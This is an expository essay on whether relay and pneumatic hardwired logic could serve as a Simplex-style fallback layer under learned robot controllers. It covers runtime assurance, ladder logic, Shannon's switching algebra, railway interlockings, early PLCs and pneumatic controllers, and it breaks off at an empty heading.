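# Relay and Pneumatic Logic as a Fallback Layer Under Learned Robot Controllers

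## The question and the parts of a robot control system

Relay logic and pneumatic logic control machines automatically without a computer. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens or closes, and an engineer can wire several together so that a motor runs only when, for example, a guard is shut and an oil pump is turning. Pneumatic logic does similar work with valves and compressed air. Both are forms of hardwired logic, in which the wires, contacts, valves and tubing determine what the circuit does, and there is no stored program for a fault to corrupt. Factories relied on such circuits for much of the twentieth century, and many machines still use a few of them for the emergency stop.

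Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a controller whose mapping from sensor data to actions was learned in training rather than programmed. A learned policy can fail in ways its makers did not foresee. One remedy is to add a fallback layer, a simpler, non-learned system that can take control of the motors away from the policy. The proposal is that relays or valves could form that layer, and that they would suit it because they have no software.

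### From camera to motor

Suppose a learned policy moves a robot arm bolted to a kitchen counter, and the arm's task is to carry a cup of hot tea to a person sitting beside it.

Cameras film the scene, and a sensor in each joint measures the joint's angle. The policy, running on a computer, turns the images, the angles and the instruction ("bring me the tea") into commands for the joints. Motor drives, which are power electronics with their own small processors, convert those commands into currents in the motor windings. Then the cameras take new images and the cycle repeats. *rMuscle* (2026), a paper on making robot policies run faster, calls this the observe–infer–execute loop and gives 4 to 40 passes through the policy as typical for one task. On many arms, each joint also has a brake that a spring clamps shut and an electric current holds open, so losing power locks the joint.

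The policy on this arm is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers make one by taking a neural network already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to a 2023 model called RT-2 and put most recent VLAs at 3 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In their notation the policy is a probability distribution

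$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}],$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, $q_t$ for the robot's own joint readings, and $A_t$ for a "chunk" of the next $H$ actions. The model π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, fits this scheme. Its developers, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a vision-language network of 4 billion parameters coupled to an "action expert" of 860 million, which generates a short trajectory of commands for the joints or for the robot's hand.

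Chunks exist because large networks are slow. According to figures that Kadam and Parsa collected, GR00T N1, a humanoid model from Nvidia, needs about 64 milliseconds to compute 16 actions and sends them out at 120 per second. A full chunk therefore covers about 0.13 seconds, during which the robot may be acting on an old image. Developers can make the robot replan before it has used up the chunk, but *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) notes that this requires more computation and creates more joins between chunks that the model generated separately. If the robot runs out of actions, the controller in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) pauses it until a new chunk arrives. This pause is already a crude fallback, but it doesn't protect against a policy that delivers wrong actions on time.

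The policy often does not run on the robot. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, every model whose hardware was reported ran on a desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud, and embedded robot hardware ran only the on-board part of split systems. The arm may therefore receive its commands over a network from a machine in another building.

### Why nobody can check a learned policy line by line

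In an ordinary control program, an inspector can find, read and test the line that cuts the motor when the guard opens, but a VLA has no such line. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) explain in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that models of this kind get their behaviour from patterns in very large bodies of training data, not from explicit rules, which makes it hard to write a human constraint into the decision process. If the arm reliably keeps the cup level, that tendency is spread over billions of numbers in the model, and an inspector could not identify the ones responsible.

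The arm's behavior also depends on the prompt, so the parameters alone don't determine it. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on failed attempts as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies fast, high-quality, mistake-free motion. This approach lets the developers use far more data, but the same parameters are trained on both careful and clumsy motion, and the prompt helps select between them.

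*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, runs into severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to large models. Specification is arguably the worse problem, because safety requirements concern objects and people, whereas the network's inputs are pixels, and nobody has a formula over pixels for "do not scald the person". Evidence from testing is also discouraging. Kadam and Parsa review findings that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

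### The Simplex architecture

Well before VLAs existed, engineers had a design for using a controller they could not verify. It grew out of the worry that a software upgrade might bring down a working factory. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, called the design Simplex and demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised cart must keep balanced upright. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked, and the control did not get worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. In 2001 Lui Sha gave the general principle its usual name, "using simplicity to control complexity".

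Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program always works but cannot prove this for a fast one. They can still use the fast program if it cannot add, delete or change items, a simple check tests whether its output is in order, and the slow program takes over whenever the output is wrong or late. A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list because the correct command may be unknown. Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to, and allows even an incorrect command if the machine would still be within its stability margin.

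A Simplex system therefore has four parts. A high-performance controller, which nobody has verified, does the work in normal running. A simple trusted controller can keep the machine safe, perhaps with poor performance. A monitor follows the state of the machine, and a switch decides whose commands reach the motors. Write $x$ for the state, $f(x,u)$ for the next state under command $u$, and $R$ for the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the machine out of danger. The rule is to pass the high-performance controller's command $u$ only if

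$$f(x,u) \in R,$$

and otherwise to use the trusted controller.

$R$ must be smaller than the set of states that are safe at this moment. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a car 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it will crash in one second unless it brakes. If its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, it needs $v^2/2a = 9/6 = 1.5$ metres to stop, so a monitor that acts when the wall is 1 metre away acts too late.

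The idea is in use beyond pendulums. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has an elaborate normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws, and the plane should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system on a physical wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

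### Which parts relays or valves might replace

Alternatives to Simplex include the safety filter, which solves an optimisation problem in every control cycle to find the smallest correction to an unsafe command, and blending, which mixes the two controllers' outputs in continuously varying proportions. Both need arithmetic in every cycle. Simplex instead switches between two sources, which a relay contact can do.

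The switch is the easy part to replace. In the kitchen, relay contacts could sit in the supply to the motor drives and the brakes. When they open, the motors lose power and the brake springs clamp the joints, whatever commands the policy's computer is sending. On an air-powered robot, a valve could vent the cylinders. When the fallback layer takes control in this way, it is called a trip.

The monitor is more difficult. Jäger and colleagues mention that $R$ is commonly stored as an ellipsoid $x^{T}Px \le c$. Testing whether a state lies inside it requires multiplying sensor readings together, but a plain relay circuit only combines on/off signals, such as whether speed is below a limit or the elbow is inside its permitted range. Together, such limits describe a box, which must fit inside the ellipsoid for safety. With two measured quantities, the largest such box covers at most 64% of the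 ellipse, and with six it covers about 6% of the ellipsoid. The relay circuit would trip falsely in all the remaining states, even though the robot could have recovered from them. More relays can combine several boxes, but this sacrifices the simplicity that made relays attractive.

On the kitchen arm, the trusted controller is just the spring in the brake. Moving this part out of ordinary software has a precedent. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) pointed out that a verified program still depends on an operating system and a processor that can fail. They added dedicated hardware alongside the software to cover those faults, and their pendulum design withstood the software and operating-system faults they injected. Relays would move the controller further from ordinary software, but would give up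 most of its computing ability.

### Stopping the robot or continuing to control it

A balancing pendulum shows why that loss can matter, because it falls over when its power is cut. Sha and colleagues made the safety controller an optional component for physical systems that are not fail-safe. A fail-safe system comes to rest without causing damage when it has a fault, so a fallback that only stops it is enough. An aircraft, a pacemaker or a balancing pendulum needs a fallback that keeps controlling it. A humanoid robot may need one too, because it might have to kneel before it can safely lose power.

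A stopping fallback needs a safe state, which is a condition in which the hazard is absent and which the robot can hold without the policy. The kitchen arm usually has one, because it is bolted down, its brakes hold it up, and holding a cup of tea still harms nobody. But if the arm has already pinned the person's hand against the counter or started to tilt the cup, locking the brakes keeps the hand pinned or the cup tilted.

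### The proposal as an argument

Set out in full, the case for hardwired logic under a learned policy rests on six premises.

1. Faults in the hardwired logic itself mostly stop the robot, and seldom leave it running without protection.
2. Software faults cannot reach the hardwired logic.
3. The hardwired logic does not tend to fail on the same occasions as the policy.
4. It can sense the policy's dangerous failures.
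5. It has a safe action to take once it has sensed one.
6. It does all this better than a programmable safety controller, a computer built and certified for safety functions.

If all six hold, a robot's designers should put relays or valves under the policy. Without the sixth, hardwired logic might still work, but the designers would have no reason to prefer it.

Premises two and three are easy to confuse. Premise two is about isolation, which means that a fault in the policy or its computer has no path to alter the fallback's inputs, logic, power or output. Sha requires something close to this, called protection, which means that faults in the unverified component must not corrupt the trusted one. Premise three is about whether the two layers' failures are statistically independent. Steam from the kettle could make both layers fail together, without any software fault reaching the relay,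 if it fogged the arm's cameras and also blocked a light beam meant to trip the relay when a hand came near.

Simplex researchers acknowledge the limits of premise four. Crenshaw writes that a Simplex system is only as safe as the properties it can monitor, and the early pendulum could not have survived a corrupt sensor. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car commands that were wrong for its mission but would not necessarily cause a collision, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Over 108 runs, a Simplex monitor of physical safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. The monitor's design made this failure almost inevitable, because it had no data about checkpoints or restricted areas. Similarly, a relay that enforces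 a speed limit on the kitchen arm will trip if the arm lunges, but not if it slowly pours tea into the person's lap.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on premises four and five. Call an occasion on which the fallback ought to trip a demand. Let $s$ be the share of demands that the fallback senses, $q$ the chance that the circuit then does not act, and $a$ the share of trips that actually remove the hazard. The fallback prevents harm on a fraction

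$$s\,(1-q)\,a$$

of demands. Take some invented figures: $s = 0.5$, $q = 0.001$ and $a = 0.9$. The result is 0.45. A perfect circuit, with $q = 0$, still gives 0.45 to two decimal places, while better sensing, with $s = 0.9$, gives 0.81.

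## How relays and mechanical switches carried out control logic

A relay has a coil of wire and one or more pairs of metal contacts. Current in the coil magnetises an iron core, the core attracts a hinged piece of iron called the armature, and the armature moves the contacts. Engineers say the relay "pulls in". When the current stops, a spring pushes the armature back and the relay "drops out". The contacts are in a separate circuit from the coil, and *Ladder Logic and Programmable Logic Controllers* (Stolp, 2020) points out that they can carry much more current than the coil needs. A relay big enough to switch a motor is called a contactor.

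A normally open contact conducts only while the relay is pulled in, and a normally closed contact conducts only while the relay is dropped out. "Normally" means with no current in the coil, which may not be the machine's usual state. A relay that keeps a brake released, for example, may stay pulled in all day. On a push button, "normally" means that nobody is pressing it.

### Logic and memory from contacts

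Two contacts in series, one after the other on the same wire, pass current only if both are closed, so they perform AND. Two contacts in parallel, on branches that split and rejoin, pass current if either is closed, so they perform OR. A normally closed contact performs NOT. An engineer can combine these contacts to build any on/off condition, though some inputs need more than one contact. To invert the result of a whole network, the engineer connects the network's output to a relay coil and uses that relay's normally closed contact.

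The *Ladder Logic* chapter of *Lessons In Electric Circuits* gives the example of a large furnace. Its burners can light only if the fuel pressure is neither too high nor too low, the fan is moving air, and the exhaust damper and access door are in position. Switches check these conditions, called "permissives". The engineer wires all the switches in series with one coil, so a single open switch keeps the burners off. A relay monitor on a robot would apply its box of limits through a similar chain.

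A reversible motor uses two contactors, one to connect it for forward running and one to swap two of the supply wires for reverse. If both closed at once, they would short-circuit the supply. The engineer prevents this with an interlock, wiring a normally closed contact of each contactor in series with the coil of the other so that while either contactor is closed, the other cannot close.

Relays can also store information. A push button springs open when the operator lets go, so a motor wired straight to it would stop. The usual solution is to connect one of the contactor's own normally open contacts in parallel with the Start button. Pressing Start energizes the contactor's coil, which closes the contact, and the contact keeps current flowing to the coil after the button opens. This is called a self-holding or "seal-in" circuit. Pressing a normally closed Stop button, wired in series, cuts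 the current to the coil. Releasing Stop does not restart the motor, because the contactor's own contact has opened. The motor also stays off when power returns after a cut, until someone presses Start.

Course notes from Walla Walla University apply the same idea to a cylinder that picks up parts. The motion starts when a part is ready and the cylinder is retracted. It then holds itself on until the cylinder is fully extended or someone presses the emergency stop.

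### Limit switches, timers, drums and counters

Limit switches would typically detect the cylinder's two end positions. A limit switch has a lever or roller that a moving part of the machine pushes when it reaches a set position. Its output is a single bit that indicates whether the part is there.

Timers supplied delays. In one common pneumatic type, a small bellows fills or empties through an adjustable needle valve after the coil changes state, and the contacts switch only when the bellows has moved far enough. Clockwork timers used a spring or a small constant-speed motor to turn a cam through gears. Lessons In Electric Circuits gives an example of a delay that can help protect equipment. A large fan keeps spinning after its motor stops, so a timed contact holds the reverse circuit open for several seconds while the fan slows down.

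Engineers used drum sequencers to run a fixed series of steps. A motor turns a drum studded with pegs or cams, and each one presses a switch during its own part of the turn. Older washing machines worked this way. A drum that turns at constant speed goes on to the next step whether or not the machine has finished the last one, so some designs advanced only when a limit switch confirmed that the step was finished. Counters used a ratchet wheel that moved one tooth per electrical pulse and closed a contact at a preset number. These devices had a sizeable market. Ball (2015), in *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)*, cites a trade magazine's survey from September 1970 that listed about 60 timing and sequencing devices.

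### Reading a ladder diagram

Engineers draw relay logic as a ladder diagram, because a drawing of where each component sits in the cabinet is useful for finding a loose wire but nearly useless for following the logic. Two vertical rails represent the two sides of the power supply, and each horizontal rung between them is one circuit, with switches and contacts on the left and a coil, lamp or valve on the right. A coil pulls in when closed contacts form an unbroken path to it from the left rail. A coil and all its contacts carry the same label, even on rungs that are far apart. All the rungs in a relay panel are live at the same time, unlike steps in a program.

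Lessons In Electric Circuits recommends connecting the relay coil directly to the earthed side of the supply. If the insulation on the wire between switch and coil then wears through and the wire touches earthed metal, the coil gets no current, and closing the switch blows the fuse. If the switch were on the earthed side instead, the same damage would power the coil even with the switch open.

### A press that needs both hands

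In a small press, the ram comes down while coil $M$ has current, and a spring raises it when the current stops. The ram should come down only if the guard is shut, the operator is pressing two buttons, one with each hand, and the ram has not reached the limit switch at the bottom. Four contacts in series with the coil would do this, but an operator in a hurry could tape one button down and work the press with one hand, leaving the other free to get under the ram. A second relay, $R$, makes this harder by requiring the operator to release both buttons before each new stroke.

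In the diagram, `| |` is a normally open contact, `|/|` is a normally closed contact, and `( )` is a coil. $G$ is the guard switch, which the guard presses when it is shut, $A$ and $B$ are the buttons, and $S$ is the limit switch.

```
 |    G       S           A        B                  |
 |---| |-----|/|-----+---|/|------|/|---+----( R )----|
 |                   |                  |             |
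 |                   |        R         |             |
 |                   +-------| |--------+             |
 |                                                    |
 |    R       A           B                           |
 |---| |-----| |---------| |-----------------( M )----|
```

With 1 for "on" or "pressed", multiplication for AND, + for OR and a bar for NOT, the two rungs are

$$R_{\text{new}} = G\,\bar S\,(\bar A\,\bar B + R_{\text{old}}), \qquad M = R\,A\,B.$$

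One stroke goes as follows.

| Moment | $G$ | $A$ | $B$ | $S$ | $R$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard shut, hands off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One button pressed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both pressed, ram comes down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ram reaches the limit switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ram has risen, buttons still held | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both released | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

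The third and fifth rows have the same four inputs, but the ram comes down in only one of them because the state of $R$, the circuit's memory, is different. If someone has taped button $A$ down, $\bar A\,\bar B$ stays at 0 after the first stroke, so $R$ cannot pull in again and the press won't start. Opening the guard halfway through a stroke drops out both relays, and shutting it again does not restart the ram while the operator is still holding the buttons.

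If the wire to the guard switch breaks, no current reaches $R$ and the press stops, just as it would if the guard were open. A break in the second rung also stops the press. If the wire to the normally closed contacts of the buttons breaks during a stroke, $R$ stays energized through its own contact until the ram reaches the bottom, and then the press will not start the next stroke.

The Boolean expression does not guarantee this behaviour. The engineer could have chosen a guard switch that closes when the guard opens, connected it to an extra relay $K$, and put a normally closed contact of $K$ where $G$ is now. The logic would be the same, since NOT NOT $G$ equals $G$. But if the wire to that switch broke, $K$ could not energise, and the press would run with its guard open and give no sign of a fault. Lessons In Electric Circuits advises designing for the most likely failure, and ranks open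 circuits, such as broken connections and blown fuses, as more likely than short circuits. Even the safer version of the press circuit does not protect against a short across the guard switch.

### Shannon's algebra

Writing a relay circuit as an equation goes back to the 1930s, when Claude Shannon published a paper drawn from his master's thesis at MIT. *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (Shannon, 1938) assigned every two-terminal circuit a "hindrance" of 0 if closed and 1 if open. Addition meant series connection and multiplication meant parallel connection, the reverse of the convention in the press equations. Only one of his postulates, $1 + 1 = 1$, differs from ordinary arithmetic. It holds because two open circuits in series are still open. Since each variable has just two values, he could prove a theorem by checking every case. The rules matched the logic of true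 and false propositions founded by George Boole, so any theorem of that logic was also a theorem about relays.

An engineer could now simplify a circuit on paper before building it. In one of Shannon's examples, the expression

$$W + W'(X+Y) + (X+Z)(S+W'+Z)(Z'+Y+S'V)$$

needs 13 contacts, and it reduces to $W + X + Y + ZS'V$, which needs six. The self-holding relay, which he called a "lock-in" circuit, came out as $X = RX + S$: relay $X$ pulls in when $R$ closes and stays in until $S$ opens, whatever $R$ does afterwards. Relay $R$ of the press has the same form.

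Shannon also found that, in circuits made only of series and parallel connections, the condition that needs the most contacts is whether an odd or even number of the $n$ inputs are on. It takes $3\cdot 2^{n-1} - 2$ contacts, or 1,534 for ten inputs. The layout used to switch a light from several places can test the same condition with $4(n-1)$ contacts, or 36 for ten inputs.

His last example was a relay circuit that adds two binary numbers, and he wrote that relays could perform any operation that can be completely described in a finite number of steps with words like "if", "or" and "and". In principle, then, relays could carry out the ellipsoid test that Simplex monitors use, but the circuit would not be simple. With six sensor readings of eight bits each, a straightforward design would have to form 21 products, which would take roughly 1,200 one-bit adders, each made of several relays.

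Practising engineers were slow to adopt the algebra. *The engineer's "peculiar sort of frustration" with Shannon's Boolean algebra* puts the delay at about a decade. Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, found that the algebra was at first usable in only a few situations, and only alongside other techniques and the engineer's own know-how. One difficulty is that the basic analysis in Shannon's own paper assumes that relays act instantly and that all their contacts move together. He treated delays separately, and the algebra does not cover broken wires.

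### Railways and lifts

Railway signalling was one of the largest uses of relay logic. An interlocking is equipment that prevents a signalman from clearing signals for two trains whose paths conflict, or from clearing a signal over points (movable rails) that are set the wrong way. Early interlockings were mechanical. The signalman pulled levers connected to steel bars, and the bars blocked any lever whose movement would be unsafe.

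Railway signalling also needed information about where the trains were. On Christmas Eve 1910, a signalman at Hawes Junction in northern England forgot that two coupled engines were standing at his signal and cleared the line for an express, which ran into them. Nock (1956), in *Power Interlockings*, credits this accident with the wide adoption of the track circuit in Britain. A track circuit feeds a small current through the rails to keep a relay energized. When a train is present, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current bypasses the relay, and the relay drops out. A dead battery or a broken wire also makes the relay drop out, so these faults hold up traffic but do not let a second train into an occupied section.

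With track circuits, relays could do the whole job. Where two lines merge, the condition for clearing the signal on line 1 might be

$$C_1 = Q_1\,P_1\,T\,\bar C_2,$$

where $Q_1$ is the signalman's request, $P_1$ means that the points lie correctly for line 1, $T$ means that the track ahead is empty, and $C_2$ is the clear signal for the other line. A real interlocking has many such conditions and also keeps the points locked while a train is passing over them.

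When the London and North Eastern Railway introduced relay interlocking, operating officers disliked that a signalman could turn a thumb switch for a forbidden movement. With the old frames, he could not move a locked lever. Now safety depended entirely on the relays, which would not respond to the switch if the movement was forbidden. Nock recalls that this was so contrary to established practice that many signal engineers openly criticized it. A fallback layer under a learned policy would likewise leave the policy free to request any movement and would block the forbidden ones.

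Railways had two advantages that a robot may lack. Trains run on rails, so a few hundred on/off detectors can supply all the information the logic needs, whereas a track circuit can't detect a person beside the kitchen arm. A train that has stopped at a red signal is also usually safe where it is. Relay interlocking still depends on correct wiring, and a stray wire caused the Clapham Junction accident of 1988.

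Lifts used relays in much the same way. Pressing a call button energised a relay, which kept itself energised until the car arrived and a switch at that floor broke its circuit. Two interlocked relays set the direction of travel. A separate series chain ran through the door locks, the limit switches at the top and bottom of the shaft, and a switch that opened if the car went too fast. Any open contact in the chain cut power to the motor and the brake, and a spring then clamped the brake shut, as on the kitchen arm. This could leave passengers waiting for rescue.

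### Speed, wear and size

A general-purpose industrial relay typically takes 5 to 20 milliseconds to pull in or drop out, and large contactors often take longer. Delays add up when one relay drives another. Three relays in a row at 15 milliseconds each take 45 milliseconds. In that time, a robot hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 4.5 centimetres, and the brakes have not yet begun to act. Even at its slowest, the software switch of Jäger and colleagues decided more than ten times as fast, though it too would have to wait for the motors and brakes.

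Relay contacts wear out mainly because a small arc burns them whenever they interrupt a current. Manufacturers commonly rate relays for tens of millions of operations with no load and a few hundred thousand at full load. A relay rated for 300,000 operations at full load would last about 35 days if it switched that load every 10 seconds. In a fallback layer that trips once a week, the same relay would take thousands of years to wear out from arcing, and the concern would instead be that a contact had stuck while idle.

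Relay systems could be very large. At Thirsk in Yorkshire, which had an early relay interlocking, turning one thumb switch could set 14 pairs of points and clear a signal in six seconds. Nock reports that the control panel was 12 feet long, whereas a conventional power frame would have needed 170 levers and 24 feet. The York interlocking of 1951 handled 294 signals, 330 sets of points and 825 routes. Many such installations have lasted. Deutsche Bahn (2020), using 2018 figures, counted 1,234 relay interlockings in Germany, 47% of the total. A government answer to the Bundestag (2026) still lists relay types, with a condition grade of 4.3 compared with 3.8 for modern ones, on a scale where lower is better.

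### Why General Motors wanted relays gone

Relays were less popular in factories than on railways. In the late 1960s the Hydra-matic division of General Motors made more than 2 million transmissions a year on long automatic lines. Ball describes one that was 420 feet long, with 58 work stations and 329 cutting tools. Control cabinets stood in a row beside such lines, usually one per machine, and held relays, timers, sequencers and motor starters. Heat, arcing, electrical noise and unreliable components caused frequent faults, and General Motors estimated that downtime on one line cost $1,600 a minute. According to Ball, everyone from the electricians to top management wanted to get rid of relay panels.

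In 1968 the division's engineers wrote a specification for a "Standard Machine Controller". The controller had to use solid-state electronics, survive vibration and nearby high voltages, keep its program through a power failure of up to 12 hours, and be easy to reprogram. Ball gives its size as 32 inputs, expandable to 256, and 16 outputs, expandable to 128. Three companies delivered prototypes in 1969: Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), Information Instruments, and Bedford Associates, whose new manufacturing company was named Modicon. Such machines became known as programmable logic controllers, or PLCs.

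All three machines met the specification, but only the Modicon 084 lasted at the plant, where it stayed in service for more than ten years. Its advantage was that the plant's electricians could program it by keying in a ladder diagram, much as they would have drawn one for a relay panel. The other two required programs written as Boolean statements, which suited computer engineers. DEC's machine also stored its program in woven wire on a memory board, and the plant had to send the board back to the company for about a week to change the program.

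The PLC kept the relay panel's connections to the machine. Its terminals accepted the same 120-volt signals from push buttons and limit switches, and its outputs drove the same contactors. Inside the PLC, however, the coils and contacts existed only as bits in memory, so an engineer could use one input in a hundred places without buying a hundred contacts, and could change the logic without rewiring. Later PLCs could also exchange data with other computers. But the PLC relied on a stored program, whereas relays are attractive as a fallback mainly because they don't have one. The wiring also still needed care. Lessons In Electric Circuits shows a PLC program in which a broken wire to the Stop button leaves the operator unable to stop the motor. The fix is to use a normally closed button and reverse the contact in the program.

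Factory results suggest that relays were less dependable than the programmable controllers that replaced them. General Motors reported 26 control failures a month for every 100 machine inputs with relays, against a projected 8 with the new controller, and half the hours of electrical maintenance. These figures came almost entirely from one DEC unit that had run for nearly a year. *Programmable Logic Controllers* reports 60% less downtime with the Modicon than with relay control. A fallback layer with five inputs would fail about 1.3 times a month at the relay panels' rate. That estimate is probably far too high for relays that seldom switch, because the production-line relays switched constantly in hot cabinets. The General Motors count also doesn't separate failures that would have stopped a machine from those that would have left it running without protection.

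## How compressed air carried out control and logic

Twentieth-century factories used compressed air for both continuous control and logic. In a continuous controller, the pressure in a tube represented a quantity such as temperature, and the instrument continuously adjusted a valve to hold that quantity steady. In pneumatic logic, the pressure was either on or off, like the current to a relay coil, and small valves combined these signals with AND, OR and NOT.

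Continuous pneumatic controllers are older than the transistor, which dates from 1947, but pneumatic logic is not, though both are sometimes called "pre-transistor" technology. *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993) credits the controller's central mechanism, the flapper and nozzle, to Edgar Bristol of the Foxboro Company in the winter of 1913–14. Åström, in *Process Control*, traces it back to Johnson in 1885.

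Pneumatic logic as a product came much later. Fluidics, in which jets of air switch one another with no moving parts, began in 1959 at the US Army laboratory later named Harry Diamond Laboratories. In *Pneumatic Logic*, Haertel (1985) dates moving-part logic, which uses small valves, to 1964 and says it took until 1970 to gain a foothold. By then General Motors was already trying out the first PLCs. A few devices were older, such as a one-way fluid valve without moving parts that Nikola Tesla patented in 1920, but nobody was selling families of matching logic elements before the transistor. Pneumatic logic therefore lacks the long service record that relays built up on the railways, though its later date has no bearing on isolation.

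### How a flapper and nozzle control a process

Air flows through a narrow restriction into a chamber and escapes through a nozzle. A flat plate, the flapper, sits a fraction of a millimetre from the nozzle. When the flapper moves closer, less air escapes and the pressure in the chamber rises. Bennett reports that in Foxboro's early instruments, a change of 1% of the measuring scale moved this pressure through its whole range. The mechanism was therefore excellent at detecting small movements but crude as a controller, because it drove the valve from fully open to fully shut with almost no intermediate positions.

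Clesson Mason of Foxboro used feedback to solve the problem, and the company announced his controller, the Stabilog, in 1931. *Pneumatic PID Controllers* explains the principle with a simplified design. A beam rests on a pivot like a see-saw. At the right end, one bellows pushes up with the measured pressure $p_m$ and another pushes down with the pressure $p_s$ that represents the desired value. At the left end, a third bellows pushes up with the controller's own output pressure $p$. The beam serves as the flapper.

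1. The measured pressure rises, and the right-hand end of the beam starts to move up.
2. The beam closes in on the nozzle, so the output pressure rises.
3. The output bellows pushes the left-hand end up and returns the beam almost to where it was.

The beam comes to rest when the turning forces balance. If the bellows all have the same area, and the input and output bellows are at distances $r$ and $l$ from the pivot, then

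$$p = K e, \qquad e = p_m - p_s, \qquad K = \frac{r}{l}.$$

This is proportional action. The output depends on the ratio of two lengths, which a technician can change by moving the pivot. The nozzle's erratic behaviour hardly affects the output.

Proportional action usually leaves a lasting error. If a cooling valve must stay half open to keep a tank at the right temperature, the controller can hold it there only while $e$ stays at whatever value gives a half-open valve. Integral action removes the error. It takes one more bellows, which pushes down on the left-hand end against the output bellows and receives the output pressure through a needle valve that lets air in slowly. Let $p_r$ be the pressure in this "reset" bellows and $T$ the time constant set by the needle valve. The balance of forces and the flow through the valve give

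$$p - p_r = K e, \qquad T\,\frac{dp_r}{dt} = p - p_r,$$

and therefore

$$p = K e + \frac{K}{T}\int e\,dt.$$

Suppose the two input pressures differ by 3 psi (pounds per square inch) and $K = 1$. The output jumps to 3 psi. Air then seeps into the reset bellows, and the output must stay 3 psi above the pressure there to keep the beam balanced. A constant pressure difference drives a constant flow, so the output climbs steadily. With $T$ equal to one minute, it reaches 6 psi after one minute and 9 psi after two. If the process responds and the error falls to zero, the two left-hand pressures become equal, the flow stops, and the output stays constant.

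A restriction in the line to the output bellows adds derivative action, a response to how fast the error is changing. Ralph Clarridge of the Taylor Instrument Companies successfully tried this in March 1935 on a rayon process that oscillated under proportional and integral control. Industry later settled on signals from 3 to 15 psi. Because 3 psi represents zero, a pressure of 0 psi indicates a broken tube or a lost air supply rather than a low reading.

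For a fallback layer, the beam offers something that relay contacts lack. Bellows at different distances from the pivot add their pressures with different weights. If one pressure represented the position $x$ of the kitchen arm's elbow and another its speed $v$, a beam could trip the arm when

$$x + \tau v > c,$$

where $\tau$ and $c$ are constants that the designer chooses. The arm would then trip earlier when it was moving fast towards its limit. Separate on/off limits on position and speed cannot do this. The arm would need instruments to convert position and speed into pressures, however, and a beam that only adds still cannot carry out the ellipsoid test.

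### Logic from valves

Moving-part logic uses small valves operated by air pressure. Some contain a spool, a grooved rod that slides in a bore and connects different ports as it moves. Others contain a flexible diaphragm that pushes a plug on or off its seat.

A shuttle valve can serve as an OR element. It has two inlets, one outlet and a loose ball or disc between the inlets. Air at either inlet pushes the ball or disc against the other inlet and flows to the outlet. A plain T-junction would not work, because air from one input would escape through the other input's exhaust.

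Power & Motion's *Moving Part Air Logic Controls* describes two kinds of AND element. The passive kind always outputs the lower of its two input pressures. In the active kind, sometimes called YES, a signal at port A opens a valve that lets air through from port B. If B is connected to the full supply, a weak signal at A produces a strong output, which helps in long chains because pressure drops a little at every passive element. A NOT element passes supply air until a signal closes it.

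A pneumatic circuit can store a state in a spool valve with a signal port at each end. A pulse at one end moves the spool to the other, where it stays after the pulse ends. Power & Motion's *Basics of Pneumatic Logic* notes that the spool keeps its position even with no air supply. A self-holding relay, by contrast, loses its state in a power cut. A pneumatic circuit with this kind of valve could resume its old motion as soon as the air came back, unless the designer added a reset or chose a valve with a return spring.

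An engineer could use these elements to copy the two-handed press from its relay diagram. Two AND elements in series would combine $R$, $A$ and $B$ to bring down the ram. Every signal would also need an exhaust, because a closed tube stays pressurised, and the valve at its end stays switched, until something lets the air out. A relay coil, by contrast, loses its current as soon as a contact opens.

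### Logic from jets

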